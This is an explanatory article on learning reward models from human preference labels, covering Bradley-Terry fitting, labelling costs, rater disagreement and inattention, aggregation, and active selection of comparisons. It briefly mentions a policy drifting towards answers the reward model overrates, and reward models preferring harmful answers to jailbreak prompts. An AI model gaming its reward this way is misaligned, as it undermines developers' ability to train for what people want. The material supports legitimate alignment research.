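# Learning reward models from few human preference labels, and using simulated raters in place of people

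## How human preferences become a training signal, and why the labels are scarce

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system using people's choices between its outputs. In reinforcement learning, a system produces outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a number, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In chess, the rules of the game supply the score. Nobody has a formula for scoring a summary or a piece of advice, but most people can read two versions and say which they prefer. RLHF uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which then scores the system's outputs.

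The human choices are the expensive part because people read slowly, disagree with one another and must be paid. Developers therefore look for ways to use fewer human choices, or to have software make the choices instead.

### One comparison, start to finish

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, takes its running example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's verdicts on answers from several language models. The user's prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another answers that as of its last update the president is Cyril Ramaphosa, and adds that positions change and the user should check a recent source. The user picks the second answer. That choice, stored with the prompt and both answers, is a preference label. The label doesn't record the reason for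 the choice, which could have been the name given, the caution or the length.

Thousands of such labels go into fitting the reward model. Developers usually start from a pretrained language model, which has learned to predict the next word across a large body of text. They replace its last layer, which outputs word predictions, with one that outputs a single number. Training then adjusts the whole model until the answers people chose tend to score higher than the answers they rejected. It usually assumes the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, in which the probability that a person chooses A over B is the logistic function (an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1) of A's score minus B's. Because only the difference matters, adding ten to every score would not change these probabilities.

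Developers use the reward model to improve another model, called the policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. The policy normally starts as a copy of a model already trained to imitate answers written by people. It writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of the answers that scored well. The algorithm is usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far any one update can move the model. This stage saves human labour because no person takes part in it.

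Left alone, the policy would drift towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y the answer and r the reward model's score. The policy now gives that answer probability π(y | x), the starting model gave it probability π₀(y | x), and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose training has made an answer eight times as likely. The logarithm of 8 is about 2.1, so with β at 0.05, the value that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the answer loses about 0.1 from its score. An answer whose probability hasn't changed loses nothing. The average of that log ratio over the answers the policy writes is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two models give every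 answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to answers that the starting model would rarely have produced. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its outputs similar to those the reward model saw in training.

### From Atari games to language models

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought this approach to modern neural networks. Their systems learned to control simulated robots and play Atari games without access to the score. Contractors were given a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and marked the better one, taking three to five seconds per choice. With 700 choices, the robots nearly matched systems trained on the true score. The Atari games took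 5,500 choices, and the results were more mixed. The method could also teach behaviour for which no score existed. After 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in under an hour, a simulated robot performed backflips and landed upright.

Christiano and colleagues compared human raters with a synthetic rater, a program that could see the true score and always picked the clip that had earned more. On the robotics tasks, a human label was between half as useful and just as useful as a synthetic one. On most of the Atari games, people did about as well as the program or slightly worse when both gave the same number of labels, and often about as well as the program did with 40% fewer. The researchers suspected that human labels were less useful because contractors made mistakes, were inconsistent with one another and worked at an uneven pace. People did better than the program in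 two cases. On a robot called Ant, the contractors had been told to prefer an upright posture, which turned out to be useful guidance. In the driving game Enduro, random play seldom overtakes other cars, and people helped by rewarding any progress towards overtaking. Each human result comes from a single run, so the exact ratios deserve little weight.

That synthetic rater was reliable because its ratings were based on the games' true scores. Written answers have no true score, so any program that rates text in place of people has to estimate how those people would have rated it.

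In 2017 the labels were also cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 of them took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, against roughly $25 for computing, and concluded that further savings on labels would bring diminishing returns. Labelling text took much longer. Stiennon and colleagues, who trained models to summarise Reddit posts, collected 64,832 comparisons, which took thousands of hours of labellers' time. Labellers first wrote down what they took each summary to mean, without seeing the post, and then compared the two summaries on a nine-point scale. The reinforcement learning stage then ran for a million episodes, and in each one the reward model scored a summary without human help.

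People preferred the resulting summaries to Reddit users' summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only by imitation. More labels improved the reward model slowly. Between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, each doubling raised its accuracy by about 1.1%. If that trend held, another 1.1% would have required 64,000 more comparisons.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summaries to nearly anything a customer might type. They hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers per prompt, for some 33,000 prompts. Ranking yields more comparisons from the same amount of reading, since nine ranked answers contain 36 pairs. But those pairs are far from independent. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as separate data points,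 the reward model overfitted (it learned the particular examples and lost accuracy on new ones) in a single pass, so they had to keep each prompt's pairs together. Labellers preferred the output of their 1.3-billion-parameter model, InstructGPT, to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues state that the preferences were those of their labellers and themselves. A reward model trained on four-fifths of the labellers predicted the preferences of the remaining fifth 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the labellers it was trained on.

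### What a label costs

The time a comparison takes depends mostly on how much the rater has to read or look at. In a small study of paintings, *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), a comparison took 10.7 seconds on average and a direct rating 27.3, which is one reason developers ask for comparisons. For judgements of the helpfulness and harmlessness of chatbot replies, *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) reports a median of 47 to 48 seconds across 21 evaluators. Spoken explanations in that study took about five times as long as the judgements themselves. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), which used deliberately hard questions and pairs of long answers, reports 419 seconds per comparison, about seven minutes. Marking up individual passages added only 36 seconds, since the annotators had already read the answers carefully.

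One label per comparison is often too few. Any two labellers agreed 72.6% of the time in Ouyang and colleagues' study and 72% of the time in Stiennon and colleagues'. On comparisons that several people had labelled, Stiennon and colleagues found that the majority of three matched the researchers' own choice 77% of the time, up from 72% for one person. They still mostly collected single labels so that they could cover more material. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), a study of spoken and written answers, found that one human rating matched the full panel's winner on 76–78% of prompts where AI ratings of the answers were far apart, but on 49–52% where the AI ratings nearly tied. It proposes two raters for prompts where the AI ratings are far apart and three for the rest, which would save about a third of the cost on the first group. *HPSv3* (2025), an image dataset, used 9 to 19 people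 to judge each pair in its main part.

At the minimum wage that Christiano and colleagues assumed, a seven-minute comparison would cost about 84 cents, over a hundred times as much as one of their choices between two clips. Some projects also ask annotators to do more than read. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) let annotators consult language models but required them to use a search engine when checking facts and to have code executed before judging it, and held them responsible for the final judgment. For the Community Alignment dataset, collected at Meta and described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) had at least ten people label each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, and 44% of the labels came with a written explanation.

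Specialists are even scarcer than ordinary annotators. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compares sources of labels for a simpler task, marking the sentiment of text. Crowd workers finished each study within two days, and three annotations of an example cost £0.41. Students worked for course credit and needed several weeks. Experts only refined existing labels, and even that took several hours. In *GFRIEND*, Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025) name healthcare, law and finance as fields where collecting preference data is expensive and slow, but published prices per label from doctors or lawyers are hard to find. A common way to save experts' time is to use their labels to test other annotators. For *HPSv3*, 20 professional artists labelled 600 image pairs, and ordinary annotators had to label 16 of 20 pairs from that set correctly before they could start.

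The best-known collections have grown all the same:

| Source | What the raters compared | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Short clips of robots and games | 700 choices per robotics task, 5,500 per Atari game |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries of Reddit posts | 64,832 comparisons |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Answers to customers' prompts | About 33,000 prompts, 4–9 ranked answers each |
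| Zhang and colleagues | Chatbot answers, raters in five countries | 233,319 comparisons |
| *HPSv3* | Images made from the same prompt | 1.17 million comparisons |
| Liu and colleagues | Answers from public preference datasets | 40 million pairs, mostly curated by machine |

The last row differs in kind from the others. Liu and colleagues gathered existing public pairs, and human annotators worked only in the first stage, which produced about a million of them. Language models and reward models sorted the rest without further human labelling.

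### Where tests and answer keys stop

Some tasks can be scored automatically. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run a piece of code against its tests, and rewards of this kind have contributed much to recent reasoning models. They need no rater, but they cover only work that has a right answer. When Ouyang and colleagues sorted their customers' prompts by type, classification and question answering made up about 18%, and open-ended writing and brainstorming about 57%. Those prompts came from people trying out early versions of InstructGPT, so the proportions may be different today.

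Zhang and colleagues give an example where no test could determine which reply is better. A user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." One reader would want a reply that speaks to their faith, another would want a secular one, and neither is mistaken. In a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, Zhang and colleagues found that preferences varied widely within every country. The answers of 21 language models clustered in a small part of the same range of values and, in English, matched only 41% of the human preferences.

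The number of good labels is therefore smaller than the raw count. A person can only choose among the answers shown, and if all four reflect similar values, the label gives no information about a preference that none of them meets. Zhang and colleagues found that, on average, only 15% of sets of four answers sampled in the ordinary way included one that reflected traditional values. Asking a single model to write four answers with diverse values at once raised that to 60%, without taking more human time.

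### Three jobs for a stand-in

A simulated rater is any program that supplies preference labels or ratings in place of a person, and it can be much cheaper than human raters. A language model that scores or compares outputs is usually called an LLM judge. For the sentiment task above, a self-hosted language model cost at most about a quarter of a US cent per example, while a top commercial model cost about $0.36, close to the price of the crowd. People use simulated raters for three jobs, and mistakes do different damage in each.

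A simulated rater can label training data in place of people. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) traces this practice for chat assistants to work from 2022 in which a language model labeled harmlessness and people labeled helpfulness. Any consistent quirk in the simulated rater's labels becomes part of the objective the policy is trained on.

It can also score finished systems. Zhang and colleagues used a judge built on GPT-4o to place thousands of model answers on a scale of values, after checking that it was right 80–91% of the time on answers whose positions they already knew. An inaccurate score misleads whoever reads the results, but it changes the system only if someone acts on them.

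A language model can also act as a simulated user, writing the human side of a conversation so that a chatbot can be tested or trained on many exchanges without a person taking part. A simulated user has to behave like a person, but it need not rate anything. If it explains itself too clearly or never loses patience, the conversation goes differently from the start, and even a faultless judge of the transcript will be grading an exchange that no real user would have had.

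## What a single comparison teaches a reward model

A preference label records which answer a rater chose, but not how much better it seemed. The Bradley-Terry model lets developers estimate that margin from many labels by assuming that raters pick the higher-scoring answer more often when the gap in scores is larger.

### From choices to scores

Suppose answers A and B to the same prompt have scores r(A) and r(B). The Bradley-Terry model sets the probability that a rater picks A at

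p = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Fitting means searching for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. In practice, software minimises a loss, which for a single label is

loss = −log p(chosen answer)

and for a dataset is the sum over all labels. If A leads by 1 and the rater picks A, the loss is 0.31. If the rater picks B, it is 1.31.

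The gradient of the loss determines how far each label moves the scores:

∂loss/∂r(chosen) = −(1 − p), ∂loss/∂r(rejected) = +(1 − p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. Each training step moves the scores against the gradient, so the chosen answer's score rises and the rejected one's falls by the same amount. Suppose A scores 1, B scores 0, and the step size is 0.1. If the rater picks B, the less likely choice, A falls to 0.927, B rises to 0.073, and the predicted chance of choosing A drops from 73.1% to 70.1%. If the rater picks A, each score moves by only 0.027 and the prediction rises to 74.2%. The less likely label moves the scores 2.7 times as far. The fit settles where the predicted choice rates balance the observed ones. If 73% of raters pick A, for example, their small updates balance the larger ones from the other 27%, and the gap between the scores stays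 at 1.

A real reward model computes an answer's score from the prompt and the answer, rather than storing a separate score for each answer. In a simple case from the statistical survey by Liu and colleagues, the language model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers (4,096 of them for the model LLaMA 7B), and the score is a weighted sum of that list. Fitting the weights is then ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' lists, so whatever the answers have in common cancels. The two answers in the PRISM example differed in several ways at once, so other comparisons are needed to tell which differences mattered.

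Shared weights let a label about one answer change the scores of answers that no one has compared, but they can also cause errors. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof by Ge and colleagues that a weighted-sum reward model can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees on the right one. The model uses one set of weights for all comparisons, so the best overall fit may misrank a pair whose distinguishing features matter little in other comparisons. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

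The loss depends only on score differences between answers to the same prompt, so the model can learn only those differences. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt and subtracting 2 from the score of every answer to another would leave the loss unchanged. If an answer to a cooking question scores 3 and an answer to a legal question scores 2, those scores by themselves are therefore no evidence that the cooking answer is better. The scale also depends on the raters. A gap of 1 corresponds to a difference in quality that leads 73% of raters to prefer the higher-scoring answer. If raters became more careless, the same difference in quality would produce a smaller gap.

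### How much one label is worth

Fisher information measures how precisely an observation can determine an unknown number. For one label and an unknown score gap, it equals p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a rater prefers the first response. It is largest, at 0.25, when raters split evenly, and falls towards zero as they approach unanimity, because the next label is then easy to predict. After n labels on the same pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(n · p(1 − p)). A hundred labels give a standard error of 0.2 on an evenly split pair and about 0.46 on a 95/5 pair. Many rules for choosing which pairs to label start from Fisher information.

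Often a developer only wants to know which answer people prefer, and near-ties then take the most labels to settle. Suppose a team wants a test that finds a preference at most 5% of the time when raters are indifferent, and detects a real one 80% of the time. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5% test with 80% power.

| Score gap | Raters choosing A | Fisher information per label | Labels needed to tell the pair from a coin flip |
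|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.25 | about 620 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.24 | about 150 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | about 27 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | fewer than 10 |

Halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of labels. The counts assume independent labels that all bear on one question, such as whether people prefer a new version of a chatbot to the old one. (Machine labels can lower the human count, provided a human sample corrects them.)

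Reward models can usually learn from one or a few labels per pair because they pool evidence across pairs. If thousands of pairs differ in factual accuracy, each label gives a little evidence of how much raters care about accuracy, even though no single pair has nearly enough labels to show which response raters prefer.

### Slow gains from more labels

Pooling comparisons works, but its returns diminish quickly. In the summarisation study by Stiennon and colleagues, doubling the number of comparisons added about 1.1% to the reward model's accuracy, and doubling the model's size added about 1.8%. A model with 6.7 billion parameters, trained on all the data, was nearly as accurate as a single person. *WebGPT* (2021), which trained a question-answering system that browses the web, found that doubling the comparisons added more accuracy (about 1.8%) than doubling the reward model's size (about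 0.4%).

For judgements of a chatbot's helpfulness, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives a rough formula:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 · log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 · log(D / 80,000)

P is the number of parameters in the reward model and D is the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the data adds about one percentage point. Going from 72% to 75% by adding only data would then take about 590,000 comparisons instead of 80,000. The formula describes one dataset, and the same study's learning curves looked quite different on Stiennon and colleagues' summaries.

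How much a reward model gains from doubling its training labels depends heavily on what the labels are about. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models of several sizes on four public datasets. The largest gains, between 2.4% and 4.7% per doubling, came from SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety. Larger models gained less than small ones on all four datasets. These gains were measured on new examples from the same dataset used for training. On RewardBench, a broader set of tests for reward models, more data often didn't improve scores and sometimes lowered them. In one RewardBench comparison, training on 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF gave better results than training on 140,000 from an older dataset.

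Liu and colleagues, who built the Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models, saw something similar when they trained a reward model on each popular public preference dataset and another on all of them combined. None matched the model trained on their own curated mixture. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of quantity at a larger scale, with 15 million pairs derived from votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange. With more data, their models steadily improved at spotting planted errors and irrelevant answers, and the larger ones improved on questions with known answers, but results on tests of subjective preference showed no trend. Wang and colleagues suspect that some of those tests favour a particular style, such as longer answers, while their models became more neutral about style as they grew.

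A cleaner experiment uses a gold judge, an evaluator whose judgments the researchers treat as correct. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) took its labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which avoided the quirks of human raters, and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. Growth with M fit the square root of log M much better than M or its square root. On that curve, the 500-fold increase in comparisons multiplies the growth term by about 1.4. Messy human labels therefore can't be the only cause of the slow returns.

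Disagreement between raters also limits a reward model's accuracy. Even a perfect model, which always predicted the majority's choice, would be wrong about every dissenting label. In Ouyang and colleagues' study of InstructGPT, two labellers agreed 72.6% of the time. If all pairs were equally contentious, that would imply an 84/16 split on each, and the maximum accuracy would be 84%. If raters were unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest, the maximum would be 72.6%. The study's reward model predicted the preferences of the labellers it was trained on with 72.4% accuracy. It had room to improve by only 0.2 percentage points or by more than ten, depending on how the disagreements were distributed.

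Reward models can still learn from labels that contain many random mistakes. When Shen and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in 30% of the labels, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. If 80% of raters choose A in a pair, 62% of the labels still favour A after such swaps. However, the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, and confirming that raters prefer A in that pair would take about six times as many labels as without the swaps.

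Real mistakes are unlikely to be spread so evenly. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates annotators who make more errors when two answers have similar scores. The chance of a correct label is the logistic function of β times the gap between the scores, where β is the annotation quality. Labels are random at β = 0 and approach perfect accuracy as β grows. Using one β for all pairs only changes the units of the scores, so it doesn't harm the ranking, but problems arise when β varies from pair to pair.

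### Close pairs and hidden differences

In *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, July 2026), β measures attention, and it can differ for every comparison. Xing's model of the rater is

log [ p / (1 − p) ] = η + β · Δ

The left-hand side is the log odds of choosing the first answer. Δ is the difference in value that the rater would see after careful thought, β is the non-negative attention multiplier on Δ, and η is a default tendency, such as a liking for familiar formats. The idea comes from rational inattention, an economic theory about people for whom gathering information takes effort. If the rater gives the comparison no attention, β is zero and the label depends only on η.

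Two pairs of answers, both without a default, can produce the same split for different reasons. In one pair, the answers are nearly equal in value (Δ = 0.2) and the rater attends fully (β = 1). In the other, one answer is far better (Δ = 2), but the rater barely notices the worse answer's flaw because it is buried in a fluent paragraph (β = 0.1). The log odds are 0.2 in both cases, so both pairs produce a 55/45 split. About 620 labels would be enough to tell which answer is ahead in either pair, but even a million would not be enough to tell which pair is close and which has a hidden difference. A reward model fitted in the standard way gives both pairs the same small gap. This is troubling for safety because the flaws in subtly misleading answers are hard to see.

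Low attention also makes labels less informative. In Xing's model the Fisher information about Δ is β²p(1 − p), so an even split, which looked most informative under the standard model, may carry almost no information when β is small. A learner needs at least 3.24/(β²δ²) labels to tell a difference of +δ from −δ with at most a 5% chance of error. With δ = 1, that is about 3 labels at full attention and 324 at β = 0.1. A related bound for learners that choose their questions as they go depends on the total information that raters attended to, not on the number of labels, so well-chosen questions can't get around it unless they also get raters to look more closely.

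Uneven attention can also make the fitted ranking wrong. Bradley-Terry scores exist that reproduce a set of choice rates exactly only if the log odds add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. The reason is simple: (r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) is always zero. Xing constructs three items with true values of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and gives the pairs different amounts of attention. Setting the scale of Xing's example to 0.4 gives attention multipliers of 0.4 for A against B, 0.2 for A against C and 2 for B against C, which lead to these choice rates:

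| Comparison | Raters choosing the better item | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 88% | 75% |

The majority is right every time, but no scores can reproduce the rates, because the log odds around the loop sum to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2 instead of zero. The best fit, with equal numbers of labels for each pair, puts A at about 0.98, B at 1.11 and C at 0. The gradient is zero at the best fit, so each item's predicted wins must add up to its observed wins. B ranks first because it won 64% of its comparisons, while A won 60%. B got that lead from its comparisons with C, where the difference was easy to see. More labels of the same kind would make the wrong ranking more certain.

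The loop condition doesn't depend on Xing's model of the rater, because it applies to Bradley-Terry scores and any set of choice rates, whatever produced them. The same is true of the finding that a fitted ranking can reverse one of the majority votes even when those votes all agree on a single order. The distinction between close and hidden pairs, the β² in the Fisher information and the label bound all depend on the assumption that attention multiplies the difference. Xing says that the theory of rational inattention motivates this assumption but doesn't prove it. Xing also shows that if every pair can have its own default, any set of true values fits any data. This is less surprising than it sounds, since a free term for every pair can absorb anything, but it does show that a larger reward model can't separate value from attention without some outside restriction or measurement.

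Xing looked for loops that don't close in 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. Removing ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 32 models and 15,001 votes. The part of the log odds that no set of scores can represent made up 4.2% of the total variation. In simulated votes that followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, this share averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% only 5% of the time, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the 4.2% (p = 0.008).

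The effect is small, a loss of 0.0034 bits per comparison, or perhaps 0.0013 after a correction for noise. It weakens to p = 0.06 when ties count as half a win for each side. It also isn't clear evidence of a role for attention, because the votes mix many prompts and many people, and consistent people with different tastes can together produce a loop. If one rater ranks A > B > C, another B > C > A and a third C > A > B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The result also doesn't apply directly to reward models, because Arena votes rank whole models across all prompts, while a reward model scores answers to a particular prompt.

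Xing's other case study suggests that measuring response time could help. In an existing experiment, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true difference was known. How strongly choices depended on that difference varied sixfold from person to person. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer and almost none about how much closer it was. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, with averages falling from 2.2 seconds on ties to 1.4 seconds on the easiest pairs. Judging legal advice is very different from judging angles, and a rater who misses a hidden flaw may answer quickly. Still, annotation platforms usually record response times already, so it would be easy to test whether they help.

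### Raters who want different things

Raters sometimes disagree about a pair even when they have all read both answers carefully. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had labelled each pair. Annotators disagreed about the winner on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other, excluding cases where all the preferences were slight. The researchers read a sample of the disagreements from each dataset and found that length was the most common cause, contributing to 38% and 44% of cases, while errors in the answers contributed to only 14% and 24%. For example, when asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and no fact determines which answer a reader should prefer. The percentages for causes are rough because the samples were small and the researchers agreed only moderately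 when classifying the disagreements. Reward models trained on these datasets preferred one answer about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even if the training used every individual label instead of the majority vote.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what happens when a single score is fitted to such disagreement. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. They prove that, with unlimited labels, evenly sampled pairs and a score for each answer that can be set independently, Bradley-Terry fitting ranks answers by their average rate of winning against the alternatives. The same averaging put B ahead of A in Xing's example. This ranking matches a voting rule called the Borda count.

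The rule doesn't account for how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions and asks them whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 20% of the students have low incomes, and that the information is worth 10 to each of them and −1 to everyone else, because it wastes their time. Mentioning the grant has an average value of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, yet 80% of the labels are against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The labels would be identical if the low-income students cared only slightly, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover the average value from such comparisons, however many it gets. The ranking is still correct if opinions about every answer vary in the same way around their average, but value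 is lost when a few people have much more at stake than the rest.

The Borda count doesn't always pick the majority's first choice. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Most would choose blue, but red gets the highest score because it wins seven individual contests to blue's six. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) describe three equally common types of reader: one strongly wants long summaries, one strongly wants short ones and one slightly prefers medium. Medium summaries come first, winning just over 50% of their contests, even though long and short ones have a higher average value. Halpern and colleagues note that critics have long accused the Borda count of favouring bland options in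 this way.

The learned ranking also depends on which answers are in the dataset. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, raising the share of a third answer from 2% to 4% of the sampled alternatives reverses the ranking of the other two, even with infinite data. This matters in practice because language models tend to produce the same answer in many wordings. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that adding near-copies of one answer can change the scores of unrelated ones, and a correction that gives less weight to clusters of similar answers. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites another reweighting, by Hollender and Kraiczy, that makes the fitted scores respect unanimous and majority preferences. Reweighting can change which voting rule the scores follow, but the comparisons still don't record how strongly people preferred one answer to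 another.

The conflict also occurs between instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which half the labels reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness, and tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer 52% of the time. One trained only on the harmlessness labels did so 4% of the time, but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. One trained on both, which gave each answer a single score, preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. They then had the reward model predict a range of possible scores for each answer and judged answers by the bottom of the range. One version of this model preferred the harmful answer only 13% of the time, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. This caution is suitable when one of the competing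 aims is safety. It wouldn't help the low-income students, because judging by the bottom of the range would give information that divides people an even lower score.

If each person labels only one pair, a 50/50 split could mean that nobody cares or that two halves of the population feel strongly in opposite directions. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons from the same person can be enough to distinguish these cases, under assumptions about how preferences are structured. Shirali and colleagues find that pairing labels from the same user allows an approximate correction towards the average value. Both methods need a record of which labels came from the same person. The two datasets in *Diverging Preferences* were originally published with each pair's labels merged into one, so other researchers couldn't study who disagreed with whom until Zhang and colleagues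 released the individual annotations.

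## Choosing which comparisons to ask people about

A developer who can afford 10,000 labels may have millions of pairs of answers to choose from. The reward model would learn little from many of those pairs, either because one answer is obviously better or because the model can already predict the label from earlier ones. Active query selection means estimating how much the model would learn from a label on each pair, then sending raters the pairs with the highest estimates. The alternative is to pick pairs at random, which takes almost no computation and is hard to beat.

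### Doubt that a label can remove

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, divide the work into five steps, which repeat for each batch of prompts:

1. Language models write several candidate answers to each prompt.
2. The current reward model predicts a score for every answer, with a margin of uncertainty.
3. A selection rule picks two answers per prompt.
4. A rater compares them.
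5. The reward model trains on the new labels together with the old ones.

The second step is the difficult one because an ordinary reward model gives a single score without indicating how reliable it is. A common remedy is an ensemble, a set of reward models trained on the same labels but from different random starting weights. Their scores tend to be similar for answers like those already labelled and to differ for unfamiliar ones.

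Suppose an ensemble has three members, and each predicts the chance that a rater will choose answer A over answer B. They predict 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 for one pair, and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for another. The average is 0.5 both times, so a single model might treat the two pairs alike. But all three members predict an even split on the first pair, so whichever answer the next rater picks, the label gives no reason to trust one member more than the others.

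On the second pair, a label gives evidence about which members predict better. If the members start with equal weight and the rater picks A, Bayes' rule multiplies each member's weight by the probability it gave to A. The weights become 7%, 33% and 60%, and the combined prediction rises from 50% to 71%. Statisticians call the doubt about this pair epistemic uncertainty, meaning that more data would remove it. The doubt about the first pair comes from the raters' divided choices, and another label wouldn't reduce it.

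Expected information gain puts a number on the difference:

information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each member's prediction)

H is the entropy of a prediction, H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 1 bit for a 50% prediction and falls to zero as the prediction approaches certainty. The first pair has an information gain of 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and the second has 1 − 0.65 = 0.35 bits. Adding two lopsided pairs shows how the common selection rules differ:

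| Pair | Members' predictions that a rater picks A | Entropy of the average (bits) | Variance | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close call | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Open question | 0.10, 0.50, 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.107 | 0.35 |
| Probable mismatch | 0.60, 0.90, 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.028 | 0.15 |
| Certain mismatch | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |

A rule based on high entropy can't distinguish the close call from the open question. Variance and information gain both rank the open question first. A rule that picks the largest possible gap in quality would choose the probable mismatch, because one member gives A a 99% chance.

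These methods depend on the ensemble's members disagreeing about pairs they can't yet judge. But the members share their training data and usually most of their design, so they can all predict 0.5 for a pair because none of them detects a difference that matters. If raters also miss the difference, as in Xing's hidden pairs, no selection rule can reveal it.

### Information, near-ties and quality gaps

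Fisher information is largest for an evenly split pair, which seems to favour the close call. But that is the information in one label about one unknown gap. A reward model has many weights to estimate, and some pairs help with weights that earlier labels haven't touched. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, take this into account by treating each answer as the list of numbers that enters the reward model's last layer. For a set of pairs, the Fisher information about the last layer's weights is the matrix

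I = Σ p(1 − p) · d dᵀ

where d is the difference between the two answers' lists and p is the predicted chance that the rater picks the first. Their rule, D-optimality, looks for the set of pairs that makes the determinant of this matrix as large as possible. A larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible weights.

A case with two features, accuracy and length, illustrates the rule. If raters would split evenly on two pairs, and each pair differs by one unit of accuracy but not in length, the determinant is zero because neither label provides information about length. Replacing one of them with an evenly split pair that differs by one unit of length raises the determinant to 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. If raters would split 95/5 on the length pair, the determinant is only 0.012. The determinant is therefore larger for varied pairs whose outcomes are uncertain. Shen, Sun and Ton compare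 a lopsided pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is.

The study tested eight selection rules on two datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, using answers from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. It measured how well the resulting reward model ranked 500 answers to each new prompt and how good its top choice was. D-optimality and a variant that also accounts for past labels did best and varied least between runs. Both did better when the reward model was retrained after small batches of labels, the smallest of which had 125 labels.

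Comparisons between answers to different prompts usually made learning more efficient under every rule. Unlike ordinary labels, they can show how scores for one prompt relate to scores for another. But the experiment used labels from "golden" reward models and didn't test people. A reward model can compare a cooking answer with a legal one by subtracting two numbers, while people may find that comparison much harder.

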